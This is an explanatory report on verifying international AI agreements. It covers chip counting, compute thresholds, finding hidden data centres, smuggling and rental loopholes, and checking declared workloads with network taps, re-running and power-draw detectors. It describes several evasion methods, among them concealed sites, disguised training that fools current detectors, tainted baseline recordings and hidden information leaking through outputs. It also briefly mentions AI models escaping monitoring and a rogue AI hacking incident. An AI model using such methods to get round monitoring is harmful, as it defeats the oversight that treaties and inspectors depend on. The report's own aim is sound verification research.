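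Even an unreliable monitor of a model's internals can help if its mistakes differ from those of behaviour tests. Suppose the tests miss 40% of dangerous models and the monitor misses 50%. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss a dangerous model 20% of the time. If the same things cause both to fail, the figure could be as high as 40%, in which case the monitor adds nothing. Nobody has yet measured which case is closer to the truth for the most capable models, and auditors who receive only a model's answers cannot measure this.

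## Counting chips and finding hidden data centres

Inspectors can count the chips used to train a model even if they can't tell from its answers or internals what it will do. Most detailed proposals for AI treaties start with counting chips, because AI accelerators are physical objects and there are few ways to get them. They are also expensive. An H100 cost roughly $30,000 when new, so 10,000 of them cost about $300 million, not including the building to house them.

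Very few companies can make these chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all the world's most advanced processors and dominates the packaging step that joins an accelerator's processor to its memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make that memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. So inspectors at a fairly small number of factories could in principle see nearly every new accelerator.

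### Chips compared with plutonium

Many writers treat chips as AI's counterpart to plutonium and enriched uranium, a comparison that works better in some respects than in others. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Several of them propose controlling the supply of chips much as governments control nuclear material.

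| | Plutonium and highly enriched uranium | AI accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| Who can make it | Governments and companies in a number of countries | A few companies, with one making nearly all the advanced processors |
| How inspectors measure it | By weight and radiation, with errors of about 1% in a large reprocessing plant | By counting whole items |
| What traces it leaves | Radiation, and particles that cling to surfaces | Heat and electricity use, much like other machines |
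| How much is dangerous | A fairly stable amount, such as 8 kg of plutonium | An amount that falls as training methods improve |
| What a violator ends up with | A bomb, and each further bomb needs more material | A model, which anyone who has the file can copy |

Chips are easier to control in the first two respects. Measurement errors at a reprocessing plant can amount to several bombs' worth of plutonium. Chips can be counted exactly, so if a warehouse should hold 5,000 and holds 4,990, a count will show that ten are missing.

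The other three differences make chips harder to control. An inspector can wipe a wall and learn that somebody enriched uranium there years ago, but a room that once held accelerators keeps no such trace. More importantly, a trained model can be copied. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips for months, while running one copy takes far fewer, so counting chips is most useful before training ends. After that, someone who steals the weights doesn't need to repeat the training.

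An earlier study, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023), finds that some of the likely objections to counting chips are no worse than those that governments overcame for nuclear weapons. For example, a government might not want to reveal where its data centres are, but nearly all countries have told inspectors where their nuclear power facilities are, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their missile bases were. Baker's rough calculations also suggest that inspecting large data centres would cost about as much as nuclear inspections, or less.

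Baker also found that the strongest nuclear inspection systems have had no known major failures, and that all of them grew out of weaker ones. The first finding offers only some reassurance, because governments have made few known attempts to cheat under those systems, and a successful attempt might still be secret. The second is a reason to begin with a limited system for chips and extend it later. Baker's optimism depends on engineers finding ways to check chips without exposing the owner's data, and on governments caring enough about AI to accept the burden of inspections.

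Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, assessed 24 of the IAEA's tools one by one. The most promising was a database of public information. The IAEA's version automatically collects news, scientific papers, social media posts and company announcements twice a day, and analysts confirm or discard each item. A research group could build one for AI without permission from any government or company. Krawec rated voluntary reporting by developers as moderately feasible, since they already publish system cards.

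The tool closest to counting chips, an itemised list of equipment, got a low rating. Nuclear plants have to send the IAEA a list of their material, and a data centre could similarly list its chips, memory, networking equipment and cooling systems. Making the list would be easy enough, but no international body has the authority to demand it.

The concentration of supply could also make an agreement harder to reach. Hatz describes how the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, as a way to preserve American dominance, and rejected it. China could raise the same objection to a system that depends on factories in Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, most of which already follow American export rules.

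### Compute thresholds in law

Several laws already use compute to decide which models need extra attention. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks, protect the weights from theft and report serious incidents. It can try to persuade the Commission that its model doesn't pose such a risk.

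California's law SB 53 applies to models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. Their developers must publish a report on each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes laws in New York and Illinois that also rely on transparency, safety plans and incident reports.

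None of these laws forbids a large training run, but some treaty proposals would. Koopmanschap and Barten found four with specific limits. One would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, one above 10^25, and two above 10^27. The strictest limit is a thousand times lower than the loosest, so there is little agreement about how much compute is dangerous.

### How quickly a threshold goes out of date

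Compute is a proxy for what a model can do, and the relation between the two keeps changing. Developers find better training methods, so a later model can match an earlier one with less compute. To estimate how fast this happens, Ho and colleagues related a model's capability, C, to its training compute, F:

C = k × ln F + b

The number k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of the training method. Ho and colleagues estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models within each family differed in size but shared a training recipe. The average k was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by about 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297 / 0.168), or about six.

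This estimate is very uncertain. The three families gave factors of about 4, 5 and 20, and the full range was from 1 (no improvement) to 50. Progress seems to have been slower in the past. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that the compute needed to match a well-known image classifier fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, or by a factor of about 1.7 a year. The table shows how each rate would change the compute needed for a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today.

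| Yearly improvement | Compute needed after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 times (image classifiers, 2012–2019) | 5.9 × 10^25 | 3.5 × 10^25 |
| 6 times (central estimate of Ho and colleagues) | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 50 times (top of their range) | 2 × 10^24 | 4 × 10^22 |

At the central rate, if a model only just reaches a 10^26 threshold, an equally capable model two years later needs less than 3% of that compute.

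The calculation assumes that better methods help small training runs as much as large ones, but *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) explains that many don't. In an example with invented numbers, the same improvement saves 10% at 10^20 FLOP and makes a run at 10^25 FLOP four times as efficient. If real improvements are like this, somebody with a small secret cluster gains less from them than a large laboratory does, and the compute needed for a dangerous model may fall more slowly once it is low.

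Recent evidence from Anthropic suggests that compute thresholds have already become less reliable. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed data that developers usually keep secret. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that set performance records. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic founder, added that some took considerably less.

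"Most" leaves room for exceptions, and Vladimir Nesov, replying to a post in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), thinks the company's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, probably used more. Outsiders can't check the statement or Nesov's guess. They also can't check the count that decides whether a law applies, which developers make themselves.

Operations also vary in precision, because chips can work with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers. Nesov notes that Nvidia's Rubin chips are 4.4 times as fast with the 8-bit format. If a threshold counts every operation equally, a developer's choice of number format could affect whether a model crosses it.

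In September, before Kaplan's disclosure, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that SB 53 had not covered a hacking incident involving OpenAI. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), McCandlish says that relying on the 10^26 threshold alone left out an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

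Anthropic has proposed since June 2026 that rules for large developers should start at 10^25 FLOP. McCandlish expects this threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently. But if training efficiency improves sixfold a year, a tenfold cut in the threshold makes up for only about 15 months of progress.

David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, objects that a 10^25 FLOP cutoff would raise costs for smaller developers and so favour the richest laboratories. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his argument that leading models use 10^27 FLOP, about 100 times the cutoff. Four days after he spoke, Anthropic's figures showed that some leading models use less than a tenth of the amount he gave. His concern about small developers is reasonable, but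 a minimum revenue, like the one in California's law, would address it better than a high compute threshold.

### Compute as a first filter

Compute thresholds can still be useful if regulators use them only to choose which models to examine more closely. A developer knows roughly how much compute a training run will use before it starts, when there is no model to test yet. Counting operations is also much cheaper than a month of expert testing, and a threshold immediately excludes the students, hospitals and small companies that train models every day.

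A filter like this should select too many models rather than too few, because later tests can clear a harmless model, but a dangerous model that the filter misses may never be tested. Suppose a 10^26 threshold selects ten models a year and misses three dangerous ones, while a 10^25 threshold selects 60 and misses none. If a first test costs $200,000, catching those three costs an extra $10 million a year. That is a small amount for the industry but could be a heavy burden for one small developer, and the calculation would change if every selected model needed a full audit.

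Regulators could also use a proxy other than compute, but the alternatives have problems too. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Kaplan replied that loss reflects only the first stage of training. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's own capability index because the company had improved the second stage. Kaplan warns that a limit on loss alone could push developers to do more second-stage training, which has its own safety risks. Anthropic would combine tests of what a model can do, tests of whether it can escape monitoring, and measurements of how much AI contributes to building the next model.

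Total compute may be better to watch than the size of a single training run. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Although single training runs turned out smaller than outsiders had thought, the company still needs a very large number of chips, many of them for experiments and for serving customers.

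Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues on similar grounds for limits on research compute. In one of Tadepalli's models, progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If AI systems double research labour, progress speeds up by a factor of only about 1.46 if the number of chips stays the same, and by a factor of 2 if the chips double too. The exact exponents are uncertain, but researchers need chips to find out which of their ideas work. To enforce a rule about total compute, inspectors would need to know how many chips a company has, including any it hasn't declared.

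### Three tasks for inspectors

Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that inspectors must monitor every group of chips large enough to break an agreement. This gives inspectors three tasks: keep monitored chips within the rules, bring every new chip into a monitored facility, and find the chips that already exist elsewhere.

They expect inspectors to be able to check what monitored data centres are doing and track the output of chip factories, partly because each task has a crude fallback. Inspectors can have a data centre's power cut if they can't tell what it is doing, and governments can halt a chip factory if they can't track its output, but neither step deals with data centres that nobody has found.

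These fallbacks are technically simple but politically difficult. Koopmanschap and Barten leave out the politics, including how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. A Chinese official is unlikely to shut down a valuable data centre because an American inspector has doubts about it.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts the ten methods into three groups by whose cooperation they need. The table places them under the three tasks, although some could help with more than one.

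| Task | No permission needed | The inspected country's permission needed | Special chips needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep monitored chips within the rules | – | Inspections of data centres and of AI developers | Chips that report forbidden uses |
| Track new chips | Customs data, financial records | Inspections of chip factories | Chips that report their location |
| Find hidden chips | Satellites and aircraft, energy monitoring, whistleblowers | – | – |

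The search for hidden chips relies entirely on methods that need no permission, because a country hiding a data centre won't invite inspectors to it. So the searchers can use only what they can see or hear from outside.

Wasil and colleagues describe ways to evade each of these outside methods. A country can buy chips through shell companies, make its own, or use older ones that customs officers aren't looking for. It can put a data centre underground, pump the heat into a lake, or build beside a power station, where heavy electricity use attracts no attention. It can also employ very few people and watch them closely.

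### Why hidden data centres become harder to find

Epoch AI has made the best public attempt to find the world's AI chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it estimated that there were 20.2 million of the most advanced kinds and traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. It attributed another 1.1 million to China without naming the owners, and the other 3.4 million belonged to smaller companies and unknown buyers. It located facilities holding about three million chips, or 15% of the total.

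Epoch AI looked only for large, visible sites using public information, so governments could certainly find more. But 22% of the chips had no named owner. Koopmanschap and Barten think a determined search could identify most of these owners but might leave around a million chips unaccounted for, enough for a hundred data centres with 10,000 chips each. Knowing who owns the chips also doesn't reveal where they are, because a company can move them.

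Searchers can find a large data centre by its cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts. Nearly all of that turns into heat, which is usually removed by cooling towers or large water chillers. The building needs only about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3% of smaller ones do. A row of towers beside a small building therefore looks unusual from above.

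Smaller sites look much more ordinary.

| H100s | Power | What the site looks like | Data centres worldwide with at least this much power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | A small building with unusually large cooling equipment | About 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | A building with air-cooled chillers, like a hospital or supermarket | Between about 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre shipping container | About 10,000 to 30,000 |

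In 2025 Joshua Clymer built a program that looks for data centres in satellite pictures. In its test, it found all the sites above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Four sites are a small sample, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their estimate of what satellites can find rests on this one study. Intelligence agencies have sharper pictures and may do better.

Electricity records become less useful in the same way. A hundred H100s draw about as much power as a medium-sized business, and the United States alone has millions of such businesses. If 10,000 legitimate sites drew about as much power as a hidden one, a 1% false alarm rate would mean inspecting 100 of them by mistake.

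Whether a small site matters depends on what it could train. At 40% of their peak speed, 10,000 H100s perform about 4 × 10^18 operations a second and reach 10^26 FLOP in 290 days, which is long enough for searchers to have a fair chance of finding them. If the compute needed for the same capability falls sixfold a year, the training time shrinks quickly.

| H100s | Time to train the model today (10^26 FLOP) | With methods one year better | With methods two years better |
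|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 months | 7 weeks | 8 days |
| 1,000 | 8 years | 16 months | 80 days |
| 100 | 79 years | 13 years | 2 years |

Today a violator would need a site about as large as the ones satellites reliably find. In two years, a site with a tenth as many chips could do the same work in less than three months, in a building that looks like a supermarket. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect the search for hidden chips to fail first. The other two tasks become more expensive as thresholds fall, because more people could break the rules, but inspectors can still check each chip they know about.

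Some proposals cover groups of chips much smaller than searchers can find. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher and colleagues, 2025) proposes monitoring any group of more than 16 H100s. Sixteen fit into two ordinary servers, and the smallest site that satellites reliably find has over 600 times as many. Such a rule could still work for chips whose owners declare them, and would give police a reason to act on a tip, but inspectors could not verify that nobody was breaking it.

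Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that a determined government could hide a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they think hiding one near the upper end of that range would be difficult. A violator could also spread the chips over many small sites. Connections between sites are slower than those inside one building, but researchers are developing training methods that send less data between chips.

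Combining several methods helps only if they fail for different reasons. A data centre in a tunnel with its own generators could go undetected by both satellites and electricity records, so finding it would depend on someone revealing it.

Governments can try to raise that chance by rewarding whistleblowers. In the United States, people who report financial crimes can receive 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties. Wasil and colleagues mention three people who shared $83 million for revealing that the bank Merrill Lynch had misused its customers' money. A similar offer might tempt a technician at a secret data centre, but the technician might be unable to report it if the government that built it bans its technicians from travelling or telephoning abroad. Inspectors could get around this by interviewing AI workers regularly, so that nobody attracts suspicion just by talking to them.

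Preventing new chips from reaching hidden sites would make the search much easier. Inspectors would then have to find only the chips that existed when the agreement began, and those would gradually wear out. Inspectors could not simply wait for that to happen, because better training methods would make the remaining chips more useful in the meantime.

### Smuggling and remote use

Export controls give some idea of how well governments track chips today. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers have moved many there through other countries. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research group, estimated in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) that smugglers brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. If those 140,000 chips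 had all been H100s working together, they could have performed 10^26 FLOP in about three weeks.

That range is wide partly because American officials often lose track of chips after a resale, although they know how many Nvidia sells and which companies buy them first. Nvidia was also slow to recognise the problem. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate hearing on December 3, 2026 that he now believes smugglers are moving computers with Nvidia chips, according to PBS News's *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

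A treaty might work better than export controls. China has no reason to help the United States enforce controls aimed at China, but if it joined a treaty, its customs officers and police could also look for undeclared chips. Wasil and colleagues suggest building on American programmes that check whether buyers of military equipment are genuine before a shipment and still have the goods afterwards. Chips that report their own location would also help, if smugglers couldn't fake the signal. None of these measures would recover chips that have already disappeared, which is a reason to start tracking chips before there is a treaty.

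Chinese companies have also been able to avoid the controls legally by renting chips in other countries and using them over the internet. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 restricts this. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the United States now requires a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

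The rule may have a large effect. According to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access completely. If so, access to chips still limits what a strong laboratory can do, however efficient its methods.

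The rule will be hard to enforce because data-centre owners have to know who their customers are, and a Chinese company could rent through a firm registered elsewhere. Treaty designers have given this problem little attention. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, two would require companies that rent out computing power to check their customers' identities, and only one would limit rentals to countries outside the agreement. A register of chip locations wouldn't reveal such a violation, because every chip could be where its owner had declared it to be.

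## Checking what declared chips are running

Suppose a company declares a data centre with 100,000 AI accelerators and says it uses them only to answer customers' questions. Inspectors can count the chips, but they can't tell from the count whether the company also trains a forbidden model on them at night.

Inspectors need to confirm that the chips ran the declared work and nothing else. The best evidence is the code, the data and the model's weights, but inspectors who copied them could give a rival the whole model. Coe and Vaynman describe this trade-off, and most designs try to avoid it by letting inspectors check the work without seeing it.

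### Saving snapshots of a training run

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) presented an early and detailed plan for checking what declared chips are running. During training, each chip holds part of the model's weights. Under the plan, software built into the chip would save a copy of that part at random moments, on average once every ten days.

The company would keep the copy of the weights, and the inspectors would get only its hash, a short string of characters calculated from a file. Anyone with the file can calculate the hash again, but nobody can work out the file from the hash, and changing a single number in the file changes the hash. The company therefore can't swap the weights for less incriminating ones later.

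The company would also keep a transcript of the training run, with the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the weights. Inspectors would pick chips at random, check their serial numbers, look for tampering and collect the hashes. The company would then have to produce the weights that match the hashes and a transcript showing how those weights were trained.

Repeating a whole training run would cost as much as the original. Inspectors can instead start from one saved version of the weights, train on the next stretch of data, and check whether the result matches the next saved version. They need to check only a random sample of stretches. Baker and colleagues warn that a company might be able to fake a training transcript that passes this check, and that inspectors would need further tests to prevent it.

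The number of chips to inspect depends on how much of the company's stock the violation uses. Suppose a rule limits training to 10^25 FLOP, and a company secretly continues for another 10^25 FLOP over 30 days. The extra training needs about 3,900 H100s at full speed, or 3.9% of the company's 100,000 chips. Each of those has a 95% chance of having saved a snapshot during the 30 days, so a random chip has a 3.67% chance of holding evidence. For a 90% chance of finding some, inspectors need to check n chips, where:

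n = log(1 − 0.9) / log(1 − 0.0367) ≈ 62

Real training runs use chips at well below full speed, so a violator would need more chips and would be easier to catch. Assuming ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, Shavit estimated that a worldwide system for runs of this size would need about 232 inspectors. The IAEA had about 280 active inspectors in 2021. But if better training methods required a limit one-sixth as high, inspectors would have to check about six times as many chips.

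Shavit presented the plan as a set of problems to solve. Many chips already in use lack the security features it needs. The built-in software also can't easily tell AI training from other heavy calculations, such as climate modelling, so some chips would have to be exempt at first, and a violator would want to use those.

### Six layers of checks

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, intended to avoid dependence on any single method. Each layer could in principle detect violations without the others. They cover only work that occupies thousands of chips for several months.

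| Layer | What inspectors would use | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside the chip | Signed records of the code and data the chip ran | Attackers can probably defeat today's features |
| Network taps | Copies or samples of the data that chips exchange | The most complete taps need redesigned equipment |
| Physical sensors | Measurements such as power use, with re-running of declared work | The measurements leave a wide margin of error |
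| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from employees | Those who know may be few and loyal |
| Interviews | Employees' answers to agreed questions | People may lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Informants, intercepted messages and hacking | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

The chip's own security features would give the most direct view of what it is running. One of them, confidential computing, lets two parties run an agreed program on secret data and reveals only the result. The UK's AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined to test a model confidentially. Confidential computing is much harder to rely on when the chip's owner is a government trying to break it. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop defeated a certified Intel security component. Manufacturers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after the chip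 is made, and replacing four million H100s would cost about $120 billion.

Devices outside the chip avoid some of these problems, because engineers can design them for security alone and add them to existing data centres. The layers that rely on people need the least preparation, though nobody knows how well they would work against a government that chooses its staff carefully.

Combining the layers helps most if they fail for different reasons, but the three that rely on people might all fail if everyone involved were too frightened to talk. Baker and colleagues expect that violators could get around the technical layers until engineers have made substantial progress.

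Harack and colleagues reached a similar but slightly more hopeful conclusion in the same month, July 2025. They found that countries could verify many kinds of AI agreement without speculative new technology, although some would need large investments. They were much less hopeful about verifying detailed rules for mobile devices such as AI-enabled weapons, because of technical and political obstacles. They also found that research and policy work done now would make later agreements cheaper and safer to verify.

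They rated rules about computation in data centres as unverifiable today but verifiable after five years of serious effort. Devices outside the chip might take only several months of focused work to design and install, while new features inside chips would take several years to reach much of the world's stock of chips.

These are expert judgements about systems nobody has built, but Harack and colleagues made them under deliberately pessimistic assumptions. They assumed that developers will be able to train large models across many small data centres, that training methods may improve quickly, and that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, which a treaty may have to cover. A treaty that exempted small or military sites would be easier to verify but would leave more room to cheat.

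### Recording traffic and re-running the work

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) describes how two hostile governments might check each other's data centres with equipment they could add fairly quickly. The working paper, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in June, assumes that neither side trusts any complicated chip the other has made.

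The system starts with network taps, devices that copy the data passing through a cable. Suppose a customer asks an AI model a question. The process would go as follows:

1. The question enters a monitored group of servers and the answer leaves, both through a tapped cable. The tap calculates hashes of all the traffic without interpreting it.
2. The hashes leave through an optical fibre that a simple glass splitter divides in two, so the company and the inspectors receive identical copies. The company calculates the hashes itself to make sure that the tap has sent nothing else.
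3. The company stores the original traffic and writes a list of what its servers were doing at each moment.
4. Later, the inspectors choose some hashes at random. The company puts the matching data into a sealed-off computer room inside its own data centre.
5. At least three separate computers in the room, one trusted by the company's side, one by the inspectors' side and one by a third party, check that the data matches the hashes. They then run the same model on the same question and see whether they get the same answer.
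6. The computers also check the work against the rules, for example whether the model is on an approved list. They compare their conclusions, and a short result leaves the room only if all of them agree.

The inspectors never see the question, the answer or the weights. If their computer were programmed to hide part of the weights in its result, the result would differ from the others and stay in the room. A computer could still leak a tiny amount of information if it were programmed to fail at chosen times, so the two sides would have to agree on how many failures to tolerate.

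If the company can't produce data that matches a hash, it fails the check. If the data matches but the re-run gives a different answer, the company may have lied about the work, or the equipment may have malfunctioned. Cankaya leaves open how the two sides would determine which happened.

Re-running a model exactly is hard because computers round numbers as they add, so the order of addition can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still leaves 100. If it adds the two 0.4s first and then adds 100, it gets 100.8, which it rounds to 101. AI chips add huge quantities of numbers in an order that depends on the hardware, the software and how many requests they handle together. Cankaya proposes that companies record these details so that other machines can repeat the rounding. He has demonstrated this on a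 small model with about four billion weights.

If 0.1% of the records are false, inspectors need to re-run only 3,000 at random to have a 95% chance of finding at least one false record, however large the data centre is. If every record covered the same amount of work, 0.1% of the records from a data centre with 100,000 H100s would represent the work of 100 chips. That many chips would take decades to train a leading model today, though that time will shrink as training methods improve.

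Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually replace the sealed room. These cryptographic proofs let a company show that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the data. In one test that Cankaya cites, proving a single pass through a model with 13 billion weights took one chip 803 seconds. At that speed, 3,000 proofs would take one chip about 28 days, which is slow but not impractical. However, leading models are much larger, and current methods don't reproduce the rounding.

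### What engineers have built

The taps are the most mature part. Frankfurt's stock exchange already uses 60 commercial devices to record its network traffic. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* estimates that tapping the cables between a data centre and the outside world would cost less than 0.01% of the data centre's price, or under $100,000 for a $1 billion data centre. Tapping the cables between chips is much harder because they carry far more data.

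*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for a gateway device on the cables that connect a cluster to the outside. Besides calculating hashes, the device would overwrite parts of the traffic that could carry hidden messages and release the data on a fixed schedule, so that the timing couldn't carry messages either. Some of the overwriting needs random numbers. Each side would commit to a number before seeing the other's, and the device would combine the two so that neither side could choose the result.

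The gateway is meant to keep the results of hidden work from leaving the data centre, since a secretly trained model is of little use to a company that can't retrieve it. It wouldn't stop the work itself. The gateway also has to be the only way out, so guards would have to stop people from carrying out disks, and sensors would have to detect hidden transmitters. Some information could still leave in the model's answers, and the main proposed remedy is exact re-running. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes a related test, in which the company has to show that permitted work accounts for a randomly chosen output. The better the permitted work accounts for the output, the less hidden information the output could contain.

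The gateway exists only as a design and a software simulation. The simulation handled about 39 million bits a second, while a typical cable at the edge of a data centre carries 100 billion. Other engineers have built devices that clean up traffic at that speed, so the gap doesn't look fundamental. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months.

The complete system needs much more than that. Amodo Design, a hardware firm, is working on taps and re-running. According to the open-source project *Fides*, which tests a similar tap in software, Amodo judged that most of the necessary engineering tasks were not started or not on track. Even if every part works, security experts will still need time to try to break it.

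### What electricity use can show

Inspectors could also measure the electricity a chip uses. A meter on the power cable doesn't depend on the chip's software, so the company can't falsify the reading simply by changing that software. But it is difficult to work out from the reading how much computation took place.

The energy an AI chip needs for one operation depends on the number format, the data and the chip's settings, all of which the company controls. The chip's total energy use therefore gives only a range for how many operations it performed. Similarly, suppose a taxi driver declares a 100 km trip and the car can use between 6 and 8 litres per 100 km. If the car used 8 litres, the driver may have gone 100 km inefficiently or 133 km efficiently.

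Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, turned this into a formula. In slightly simplified form, the most hidden work that the energy reading can't rule out is:

hidden work = [declared work × (r_high − r_low) + s] / r_hidden

Here r_high and r_low are the most and least energy that one declared operation might use, s is the uncertainty about energy used for other things, such as cooling and idling, and r_hidden is the least energy that a hidden operation might use. Suppose a machine can do 100 operations and its owner declares 60. If each declared operation uses between 0.8 and 1 units of energy, s is 3 and r_hidden is 0.75, then up to 20 hidden operations could go undetected. The hidden operations also have to fit into the time the declared ones leave free.

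In the worst case, power measurements on Nvidia A100 chips couldn't rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the chip's full declared capacity. The figure can be above 1 because the hidden work might use a faster number format. This is a cautious upper limit, but Kimpson and colleagues also found a way to hide at least 0.41 times the capacity.

The limit fell to 0.059 when inspectors had much more information, including results from re-running the declared work. This is a large improvement, but a data centre with 10,000 such chips could still hide as much work as about 590 of them can do. Power readings are therefore more useful as a supplement to re-running than as a replacement for it.

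The pattern of a chip's electric current can reveal more than the total. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings while the chip ran 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. A program that learned from these recordings could tell training, answering and non-AI work apart with 97% accuracy, even for models it had no recordings of. Training stood out mainly because the current changes when the chip updates the model's weights.

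Gargiulo and Kulp then tried four ways of disguising training, which slowed it by 28–69%. They tested the program on each disguise after it had learned from examples of the other three. It caught three of the disguises at least 99% of the time, but the fourth only 48–88% of the time, depending on the model. An extra rule raised this to at least 98%, but they wrote the rule with that disguise in mind, so it may not work against a new one.

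### Comparing a chip with its own record

Scher and Thiergart suggest another method, in which inspectors record what the declared work looks like on the company's own chips and investigate anything that looks different. This way, inspectors don't have to guess how somebody might cheat. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reports the first known test of this method using signals measured outside the chip.

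Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of the current drawn by one H200 chip, which ran a small language model with 168 million weights. The declared work was answering requests and sitting idle, and a program learned the normal pattern from recordings of this work alone. It then checked new recordings in overlapping five-second pieces, each starting a second after the last, and raised an alarm when three of five consecutive pieces looked abnormal.

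On the test day, the chip switched between declared work and hidden training. The program detected all 188 training episodes, which lasted from about five seconds to four minutes, after a median delay of 3.0 seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. In separate recordings, it flagged at least 99.9% of the pieces that contained training, including training disguised in five ways.

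This is a strong result for a program that had no examples of training to learn from, though the headline numbers slightly overstate it. In 47 of the 188 episodes, an alarm was already on when the training began, so 141 episodes set off a new one. The chip was idle for 8.35 of the 8.8 hours of declared work, and the single false alarm came during that idle time. There were no false alarms while the chip was answering requests, but it did so for only 28.5 minutes, so the true rate during that work could be as high as 6.3 an hour.

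The test also used only one chip and one small model, while a leading developer trains across many thousands of chips and serves many models at once. Kimpson did not adapt any of the disguises to the detector, but a determined government would. Kimpson left out the type of disguise that had worked best in Gargiulo and Kulp's test.

The method depends heavily on the recording of normal work. When Kimpson left idle time out of it, the program raised an alarm almost continuously whenever the chip was idle. That would be a nuisance, but inspectors would know something was wrong. In another test, the recordings used to train the program on normal work left out idle time, but the recordings used to set the alarm level included it. This pushed the alarm level so high that the program missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarms during declared work. A company could cause the same kind of failure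 by secretly training a model during the recording.

Inspectors would therefore have to control the recording and repeat it over several days. A detector based on a few minutes of recording from a single day flagged 29% of the same work on other days. Inspectors should also occasionally run some known training to confirm that the detector flags it. Kimpson warns that even this doesn't prove the detector would catch training that looks more like the declared work.

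### From one chip to 100,000

At one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, a data centre with 100,000 chips would have about 11,000 false alarms an hour (100,000 / 8.8), far too many for people to investigate. The real number could be very different, because the rate was measured almost entirely on an idle chip. At 6.3 false alarms an hour, the upper limit for a chip answering requests, 100,000 busy chips would produce 630,000 an hour.

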